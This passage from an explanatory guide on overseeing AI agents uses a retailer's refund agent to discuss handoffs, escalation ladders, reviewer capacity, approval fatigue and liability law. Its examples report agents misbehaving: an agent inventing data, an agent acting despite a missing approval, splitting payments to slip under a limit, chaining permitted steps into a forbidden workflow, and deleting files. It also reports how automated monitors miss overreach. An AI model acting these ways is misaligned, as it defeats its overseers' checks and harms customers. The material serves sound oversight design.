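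Sharing a model weakens the check more, because a checker running on the sender's model may overlook exactly what the sender left out. If it caught only two losses in five, the fact would go missing in 11.5 per cent of tasks. Using a different model only partly helps. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Comparing the record with the order database is a more independent check than asking a second model.

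The risk also varies by step. Most of the small loss that Zeng measured with the strong model occurred when the model first put the brief into the new format. If the retailer can do only one careful check, it should probably check the first handoff, where someone can still compare the record with the customer's own words.

### Records that look complete

The travel form prevented a bad booking only because the chatbot left two fields empty. A rule that rejects empty fields may encourage an agent to guess, so "Unknown" should be a valid entry that puts the case on hold.

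An invented entry can be hard to remove. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, where in mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

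Structure doesn't correct such errors. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the chain, and the wrong name survived the remaining three handoffs in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format. No agent could have spotted the error without consulting the source, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent did that on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Each important entry in the refund record should therefore include its source, so that software can check the entry.

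Restating the task is also weaker evidence from an agent than from a doctor, because a language model can paraphrase a record and then act against it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent acknowledged that an approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway. A better test would give the receiver a specific situation, such as an account in somebody else's name, and have software compare the receiver's chosen action with the record. This would test the behaviour the payments manager cares about, though passing wouldn't prove that the agent understands the task.

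The payment tool should still check the name before it pays. When Sun and colleagues added a prompt to check authorisation just before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85 to 2 per cent, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. The check is a good safeguard, but a company that looks only at results can miss the damage, and the next agent to receive the same record may not have that prompt.

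A record can also be too long to read. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports on coding agents that took over another agent's unfinished work. In one set of 75 runs, the new agent solved 48 per cent of tasks with only the code, 56 per cent with the full history, 53 per cent with a summary and 55 per cent with structured notes. The last two results differ by one task. The full history was far longer than the notes but gave little or no clear advantage over them.

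The payments manager could read half a page on each of her 40 exceptions, but not every ticket's history. The record can link to the history for anyone who needs it. Summaries tend to leave out limits of authority before they leave out facts. The retailer can avoid this by having software copy those limits word for word from one record to the next, instead of letting agents summarise them.

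## Escalating decisions without stopping the work

If nobody in finance accepts the chair refund, the payment stays on hold and the refunds manager still owns it. That prevents a wrong payment, but the customer is still waiting for 4,800 dollars. The retailer needs a rule for escalation, which means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge because a set condition has been met. The rule should settle, in this order:

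1. what triggers the escalation
2. who receives it
3. how long that person has
4. who is next
5. what the agent does in the meantime

The most dependable triggers are facts that software can check, such as an amount, a name that doesn't match or a deadline that has passed. An agent's own doubts are a useful extra trigger. In Anthropic's analysis of how people use its models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, so the retailer shouldn't rely on the refund agent to notice its own mistakes.

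Repeated failure is another good trigger. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most requests for a person's approval with an automated check by a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent has to stop and hand over to a person after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The payment tool could likewise make the agent stop and hand over to a person after rejecting three requests on one ticket.

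An escalation should go first to the action owner, then to the deputy if the owner doesn't respond in time. How long each has to respond depends on the harm a delay would do. A refund on hold only mildly inconveniences the customer, so the limit can be half an hour, but someone needs to respond within minutes if a payment is already on its way to a stranger.

While it waits for an answer, the agent can put the case on hold, take a reversible step or abandon the task. The refund agent should usually put the doubtful ticket on hold and carry on with the others, so that one bad account number doesn't delay 1,999 other customers. It can also ask the customer to confirm the account, which is harmless and may resolve the doubt. If the customer disputes the amount, the agent should abandon the task and return the case to support.

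In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. If nobody is there to ask, the program eventually ends. Looking for another way keeps work moving, but it could let the agent get around the rule. For example, a refund agent that can't pay 4,800 dollars might try ten payments of 480, each under a 500-dollar limit. The hold should therefore cover the whole refund ticket rather than just the blocked payment.

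### The ladder for the chair refund

Suppose the agent requests the payment at 10:00 on a weekday, and the payment tool holds it because the account isn't on the customer's file.

| Time | Who receives the case | What that person must do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Payments manager | Accept it within 30 minutes | Asks the customer to confirm the account, using the contact details on file, and moves on to other tickets |
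| 10:30 | Duty accountant, by telephone | Accept it within 30 minutes | Keeps the ticket on hold |
| 11:00 | Finance director, by telephone | Accept it within an hour, or find a named person who will | Keeps the ticket on hold |
| 12:00 | Refunds manager, who still owns it | Ring the customer with a new date, and restart the ladder with the finance director at 9:00 the next day | Keeps the ticket on hold |

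Each offer lapses when the next one begins, so only one person holds an offer at a time. Whoever accepts has two hours to pay, refuse, or return the case to support. If they do none of these, the system offers the case to the next person up, and the current owner keeps it until that person accepts. A case that reaches the finance director should still have a decision by 14:00.

For a refund the agent requests at 2:00 in the morning, the time allowed for a response can start when finance opens. A payment that has already gone to the wrong account needs faster escalation. The payment tool should block the agent from paying any more new accounts, and the system should phone the duty accountant, then the finance director ten minutes later. Whoever answers first calls the bank.

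### Timed escalation in hospitals

Hospitals have similar rules for test results that need urgent attention. The *Critical Values Policy* (2023) of CHS, a health system in Buffalo, requires staff to try another means of contact immediately if a secure text message about a patient's care goes unanswered for 60 minutes. If two exchanges of messages don't clear up a question, staff must ask it aloud. Changing the channel makes sense because a second text won't reach someone whose phone is off.

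In *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, Meyer, Murphy and Singh tested a slower escalation process for patients with possible signs of cancer that nobody had followed up. Software and record reviews identified the delays. For 369 of these patients, the researchers first sent the doctor a secure email. If the medical record still showed no follow-up a week later, they tried up to three times to telephone the doctor or a nurse, and then told the clinic's director, according to Healio (2016).

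The review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports that 88.9 per cent of cases still had no follow-up after the emails, 31.4 per cent after telephone calls and 54.5 per cent after contact with directors. The calls did well, given that they were made only when email had failed. Directors received only the cases that remained after the calls, so their worse figure doesn't mean that contacting them is less effective than calling. The weak point was the week spent waiting on emails, which failed in about nine cases out of ten.

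The same review describes the wider randomised trial, in which patients received a diagnostic evaluation 96 days sooner for colorectal cancer, 48 days sooner for prostate cancer and 28 days sooner for lung cancer. Those gains come from finding the delays as well as from following up on them, so the escalation ladder doesn't account for all of the improvement.

An escalation ladder also needs someone at the top who will answer. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* reports that failed notifications fell considerably, especially for outpatients, when one large hospital added the emergency health service as a further step. An emergency service always has people on duty, but the retailer's finance director doesn't work every day, so that step needs a deputy too.

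The same hospital considered phoning doctors about potassium levels above 6.0 millimoles per litre, but kept its threshold at 6.5, partly to avoid too many calls. The retailer will also have to limit alerts to what its staff can handle.

### Acknowledging is not acting

*Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020), a review of other reviews, describes how hard it is to ensure that a test result is sent, received, acknowledged and acted on. It found weak evidence for the clinical benefits of technology in this area. Many alert systems stop at acknowledgement, because software can easily record a click.

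*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Houston researchers found no significant relationship between reading an alert about a laboratory result and following it up, just as they had found with scans. Clinicians left about 10 per cent of the laboratory alerts unread and failed to follow up about 7 per cent of the results in time.

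Overloaded inboxes may be part of the reason. Hysong's group held discussions with 44 staff at two veterans' hospitals. One doctor described getting 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each, or two to three and a half hours in total. Another had counted 150 in a day. A third complained about receiving alerts for surgeons' patients, saying "everybody expects us to be the backup". These accounts don't establish a typical workload, because they are recollections and the researchers chose the doctors partly for losing unusually many or few alerts.

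The doctors also had no way to track a patient once they had cleared an alert. Some deliberately left notes unsigned so that the system would keep reminding them until they had done the work.

Meyer's ladder avoided this problem because the researchers moved up a step when the record showed no follow-up, regardless of what the doctor had read. The retailer's two-hour limit should work the same way. Only a payment, a refusal or a return to support should stop the clock.

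### Which actions need a person

Whether someone should review an action depends partly on whether it is reversible, how much it could cost, how unfamiliar it is, and whether it affects people outside the company. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a method for sorting actions by reversibility and impact. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person.

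Escalating only the actions that are hard to reverse works well for many agents, because they take few of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, based on its own model's classifications. But the refund agent's job is to pay people, and every payment is hard to reverse, so this test alone would escalate all 2,000 refunds to a person.

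A limit on refund size narrows down which refunds to escalate, provided the retailer also caps the daily total. Two thousand refunds of 400 dollars would each fall under a 500-dollar limit but together cost 800,000 dollars.

To account for novelty, the retailer could send a person the first hundred refunds after each change to the agent's model or instructions. Effects outside the company are also a reason to escalate, since they are harder to undo.

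| Control | Refund agent's action |
|---|---|
| Log only | Reads a ticket or drafts a reply |
| Sample afterwards | Pays less than 500 dollars to the account on file |
| Delay before the money leaves | Pays 500 dollars or more to the account on file |
| Approval by a person | Pays any amount to a new account, or goes over the daily total |
| Always blocked | Changes the account on file, or attempts anything the ownership table doesn't list |

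The tiers use amounts and account records because people disagree about what is "risky". In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a rule about a new account number leaves less room for disagreement.

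Rules for single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who sees only the last step. The refund agent could do something similar by saving a new account to the customer's file and then paying "the account on file", so the table always blocks the first step.

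### Approval, delay or a later check

| | Approval before the action | Delay with a chance to cancel | Sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | This wrong payment | This wrong payment | Later payments that would go wrong in the same way |
| If nobody does anything | The money stays | The money goes | The fault continues |
| Main cost | A reviewer's time on every case | Every customer waits | A few reviews a day |

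Requiring approval suits the cases most likely to go wrong, because if the reviewer is busy, the payment is late rather than wrong. Delaying a payment so that someone can cancel it takes less work, but it only helps if somebody has a reason to check the payment before the delay ends. For refunds, the customer is well placed to check. The retailer could send the customer a message the day before paying, with the last four digits of the account and a link to cancel. It should use the contact details on file, not those in the ticket, which a fraudster may have written.

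Checking a random sample is unlikely to catch any particular wrong payment. If the agent gets two of 2,000 refunds wrong each day and the retailer checks a random 100, it will find an error about once every ten days. Sampling is much better at revealing a sudden change. If a new model version raised the error rate to 2 per cent, the same sample would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one error on the first day.

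### How many cases one reviewer can handle

Suppose the retailer has one reviewer for escalated refunds, who works eight hours a day and takes an average of three minutes a case. (Two minutes might do for a routine check, but these are the awkward ones.) The reviewer can finish 20 cases an hour, or 160 a day. A standard queue model gives the average time from a case's arrival to a decision:

Average time in hours = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

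If 5 per cent of the 2,000 daily refunds need a decision, 100 cases arrive in eight hours, or 12.5 an hour. Each case takes an average of 1 ÷ (20 − 12.5) = 0.133 hours, or 8 minutes, including both the wait and the review.

| Share of refunds escalated | Cases per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 8 minutes |
| 7% | 140 | 24 minutes |
| 7.6% | 152 | 1 hour |
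| 8% or more | 160 or more | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

Reviewing everything would take 100 hours of work a day.

The time rises so steeply because a nearly full schedule leaves no slack to recover from a busy spell. Longer waits also send more cases up the ladder. If the reviewer accepts each case when starting it, one or two of the 100 cases would miss the half-hour limit at 5 per cent. At 7.6 per cent, about 88 of the 152 would miss it, and the duty accountant would get calls almost constantly. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average time from an hour to just under four minutes.

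The formula assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that one reviewer takes cases in order without a break. It also assumes that the queue has run long enough to stabilise. At 7.6 per cent that takes many days, so if a reviewer started one morning with an empty queue, customers would wait less than an hour on average.

Other departures from the assumptions make matters worse. A lunch hour lowers the limit from 8 per cent to 7. The refund agent also works at night, so if its 100 cases arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 67 are waiting when the reviewer arrives at nine, and the backlog lasts until after one o'clock. Holding them overnight is safe, but if a half-hour time limit started for all of them at nine, most would be escalated further by half past.

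The number of agents one person can oversee is also a constraint. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that the limit for AI agents depends on avoiding excessive fatigue and keeping the error rate acceptable, but they don't give a number.

Turan simulated how fatigue might affect a reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With that number set at 50, a system that escalated all 125 actions let through 39 per cent of the dangerous ones. A system that escalated 72 per cent of the actions let through only 22 per cent, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows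 from the assumed decline, which nobody has measured in people reviewing agents.

If the retailer's reviewer became less reliable at that rate, they would be at their least reliable by about the ninetieth case of the day. Cases would still get a decision in eight minutes on average, but the last decisions would be of little use. An attacker could exploit this by submitting dozens of harmless tickets before the fraudulent one.

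### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave the figure as 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests, though people also reject plans because they want something else.

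In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

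The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may also have been quicker to click all along, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that careful developers could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

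New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns in which people interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections. The figures don't show whether interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

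Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If the payments manager has approved 50 refunds to new accounts, the system shouldn't start approving the rest for her. The paper also recommends letting people either reject one action or rule out a whole approach. She could then reject this account number, or tell the agent never to take one from a pasted email.

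Better information helps reviewers, within limits. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
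| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two displays could be chance, although the combined statement was also quicker to use. Far fewer than half of the requests that real reviewers see are unsafe, so they would probably be less alert than these volunteers. For the chair refund, a useful statement would be "This pays 4,800 dollars to an account that came from a pasted email and isn't in the customer's name."

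Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have reviewed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with some programming experience use a coding agent whose code was sometimes faulty but still passed all the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

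An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came right after the obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. A retailer that judges its reviewer by speed or confidence may therefore be measuring the wrong thing. Cutting the review from three minutes to one would triple capacity in the queue model, but it might take away the time reviewers need to find mistakes.

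### Whether to ask less often

Some companies think approval steps slow useful work. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an employee at the software company Gusto says that constant requests for permission had slowed the team. Another user left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three pull requests in the morning. These accounts come from the company selling the product, the teams chose to adopt it, and more code isn't always more useful. Still, an agent that has to wait overnight for approval gets no work done while it waits.

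Removing these steps, however, may leave a person only nominally in charge. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions now begin with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed every action in advance, and in 31, the permission request didn't make clear what the command would do. These reports don't show how often the same settings caused no trouble.

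In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people supervise better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, oversaw a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action let through about 40 per cent of those seven. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information let through about 60 per cent, even though they faced 11 requests instead of 18.

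Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules weren't especially lax, but participants then approved most of what the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so the advance rules may not be the cause. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that people will automatically review an agent's requests more carefully if it asks less often.

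The evidence counts most strongly against having a person approve every action, which is how many companies start. A retailer, for example, can have software compare names on every refund, which takes no staff time, and send a reviewer only the cases that need judgement. A model can screen further cases, though it also makes mistakes. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

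Under this arrangement, the payments manager never sees most of the refunds she is responsible for. That is reasonable if she sets the limits, reads the sample and can tighten the rules the same day. If someone else sets the limits and she has no time to read the sample, the critics are right that her oversight is nominal, even if she approves many requests.

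## Dividing responsibility among vendors, deployers and tool providers

Within the retailer, the payments manager is responsible for the wrong refund. But if a fault in the vendor's platform caused it, she can't order the vendor to fix the fault, open its logs or share the loss. Her authority comes from the retailer, which can demand from the vendor only what its contracts and the law allow.

### Who could face a claim

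The customer's simplest claim is against the retailer. The retailer owed the customer a refund of 4,800 dollars for the chairs, and paying a stranger doesn't settle that debt. The customer doesn't have to prove who was careless or explain how the agent works. This first step is fairly clear for an ordinary refund, although PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls liability for harm to consumers a wide-open question. It is harder to say whether the retailer can recover the money from anybody else.

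| Party | Why it might have to pay | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer (deployer) | It still owes the customer the refund. | Very little |
| Platform vendor | Its contract with the retailer may cover faults in the platform. | The contract probably caps what it pays. |
| Model developer | Its model picked the wrong account number. | It may have a contract only with the platform vendor. |
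| Payment provider | It sent the money. | It used the account number that the retailer supplied. |

A stranger who receives money from a retailer by mistake usually has to return it, but the retailer may not be able to find the stranger, or the money may be gone.

The missing contract with the model developer matters because American courts, like those in many other countries, are reluctant to let a business that has lost only money sue for negligence when it has no contract with the defendant. Each business therefore usually has to claim against the one it has a contract with. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it for agents, the retailer claims against the platform vendor, which can't excuse itself by blaming the model developer but can make its own claim against that developer. If one contract in the chain has a low cap, the business claiming under it bears the rest of the loss.

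The payment provider's responsibility depends on where the retailer banks. In the United States, a bank that receives a business transfer with a mismatched name and account number can generally rely on the number, unless it knows the two belong to different people. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name and number before sending a transfer in euros, and a bank that skips the check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account. But businesses that send payments in batches can opt out, and a retailer making 2,000 refunds a day might well opt out. The check also doesn't help if the agent ignores the warning. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses caused by their AI agents.

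### Blaming the software

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After a death in his family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out discounts after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

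In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, to a customer misled by Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the company's website against another.

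The case involved a small claim, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a vendor should share the cost. But the tribunal's reasoning fits the refund well, because the retailer chose to let an agent deal with its customers.

In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google published its own system's output, so this case doesn't settle how a deployer and a vendor should divide a loss either.

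Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting elevator couldn't use that defence in California, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the delay.

AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that others share the fault. In a dispute over the refund, the platform vendor couldn't argue that the agent chose the account by itself, but it could make the better argument that the retailer never told the agent where account numbers should come from.

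### A vendor that makes the decision

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court case in California, concerns whether a vendor can be held directly liable for decisions it helps its customers make. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

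American discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent", which here means a person or company acting for the employer, not a piece of software. In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to continue his claim that Workday was such an agent. It reasoned that, if his allegations were true, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates, and Workday's tools were "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The court rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency.

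In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

No statute like the one in the hiring case makes the platform vendor the retailer's agent for issuing refunds, but the court's distinction is still useful for drafting contracts. A vendor that supplies a tool for carrying out the retailer's rules has a good case that the retailer should be responsible for the result. If the vendor sells a service that decides who gets a refund, it has taken over part of the retailer's job, and the contract should reflect that.

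### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties and fines for companies, but it doesn't give the customer a general right to compensation. It distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its work. A retailer that builds a refund agent on a vendor's platform could be both.

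The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The refund agent is almost certainly not one of them. If it were, the retailer would have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. If the retailer had reason to think that using the system as instructed might endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It would have to report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The people overseeing the system would need competence, training, authority and support, and the payments manager should have much the same before she accepts her role.

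Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control". If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the retailer may meet this duty and still have no logs to show an investigator.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system without building anything. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three routes:

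- putting its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifying such a system
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the retailer's agent is good at reading order histories, and somebody in sales has it decide which customers can pay for furniture in instalments. Because that is a credit decision, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, and the original provider would no longer count as its provider.

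The original provider would still have to help. Under amendments made in July 2026, it must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor can do this with a sentence in its terms, so a retailer should check for one before putting its agent to a new use.

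The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help it will get. The rule covers suppliers of tools as well as models, but exempts most free and open-source components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of this rule and of the duty to help punishable by fines. For a large company, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

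The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by then.

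Most high-risk systems in use before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A retailer that launches a credit agent in 2026 therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would make it safer. Vendors update models so often that companies will probably argue about which updates count as significant changes.

### Product liability and lost money

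The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

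Under the directive, courts can help an injured person by ordering companies to disclose evidence and by presuming a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a faulty component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product, and when both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. No contract can limit what they owe the victim.

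The directive doesn't help with the refund. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover lost money, as ActuIA points out. The retailer can't use it either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. PocketOS would have had no claim under it for its deleted database, but someone whose AI agent destroyed their family photographs might.

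A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The debate now extends to harm during testing, which product liability law may not cover because a model under test may not yet be on the market.

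Lawmakers, including those in the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, are divided over reviving the AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green MEP responded to concerns about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would matter most for cases such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, where the victims had no contract with anyone involved. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no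 clear answer in existing law.

### Liability firebreaks

Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance. In their February 2026 paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a "liability firebreak", a point in a delegation chain where the next party must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. A party that takes on the liability in effect insures the user against failures by other agents.

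They call the first kind of liability "non-transitive". The party that accepts it can't send the user to pursue a subcontractor, though it can still recover money under its own contracts. They argue for firebreaks because a person who gives a task to an agent can't reasonably check the work of the fifth agent down the line.

Tomašev and colleagues write that an "agent" makes this choice, but in practice a company would have to take responsibility for whatever the agent accepted. They only propose the firebreak and report no trial of it.

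The best place for a firebreak in the refund is just before the money leaves. Suppose the platform vendor agrees to cover misdirected payments to accounts already on the customer's file, and the agent must stop and ask the payments manager if it finds any other account number. That rule would have stopped the chair refund, because the number came from a pasted email. The retailer would want this hold anyway, but now the vendor also loses money if its agent skips it.

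Under the second option, a vendor can avoid nearly all liability by making its agent ask for approval of everything, since each approval moves the risk back to the retailer. The payments manager would soon be approving requests with little thought, as most Claude Code users seem to, and would take the blame for the bad ones. The contract should count an approval as fresh authority only if the request showed where the account number came from and whose name was on the account. It should also limit how many requests the agent can send.

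A small vendor creates a different problem because it may be unable to cover the losses its agent causes. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent misdirect 2 per cent of a retailer's refunds, or 40 a day, at an average of 400 dollars each. The retailer loses 16,000 dollars a day, or 64,000 dollars if nobody notices for four days. If the vendor has 50 such customers, together they lose 3.2 million dollars over the same four days. A vendor with 200,000 dollars in the bank could pay them about six cents for each dollar lost.

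A vendor that agrees to cover its customers' losses may be unable to pay when they all run copies of the same agent, because their losses arrive together. The vendor might have looked financially sound when it signed, because it could have covered any one customer's loss. An insurer faces the same difficulty and may charge more as a result.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task first put money into escrow and forfeit it if the work proves bad. The work counts as successful unless the other side challenges it within a set period and posts a matching sum. This would give the retailer money to collect, but a shopper may take weeks to notice a missing refund, so the challenge period would have to be long. Fully securing all 50 of the vendor's customers would also tie up $3.2 million, which a small vendor doesn't have.

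A cheaper option is to match the agent's authority to the vendor's ability to pay. If the vendor can show 20,000 dollars of cover reserved for the retailer, the retailer can rely on the vendor to guarantee up to 20,000 dollars of payments at a time and carry the risk on the rest itself. EU product law also allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product to agree by contract not to pursue that company for its share of a claim. This protects the small company but leaves the manufacturer paying for a fault it may not have caused.

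### What the contract should cover

Vendors' standard terms mostly leave the loss with the deployer. In mid-2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial terms generally capped each company's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses. Both companies also promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims. That protection is useful to a publisher, for example, but doesn't help a retailer recover money sent to the wrong person.

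If the retailer's platform vendor has a similar cap and charges 60,000 dollars a year, losses from the faulty update would reach the cap on the fourth day. This assumes the vendor accepts that the losses were direct and its fault.

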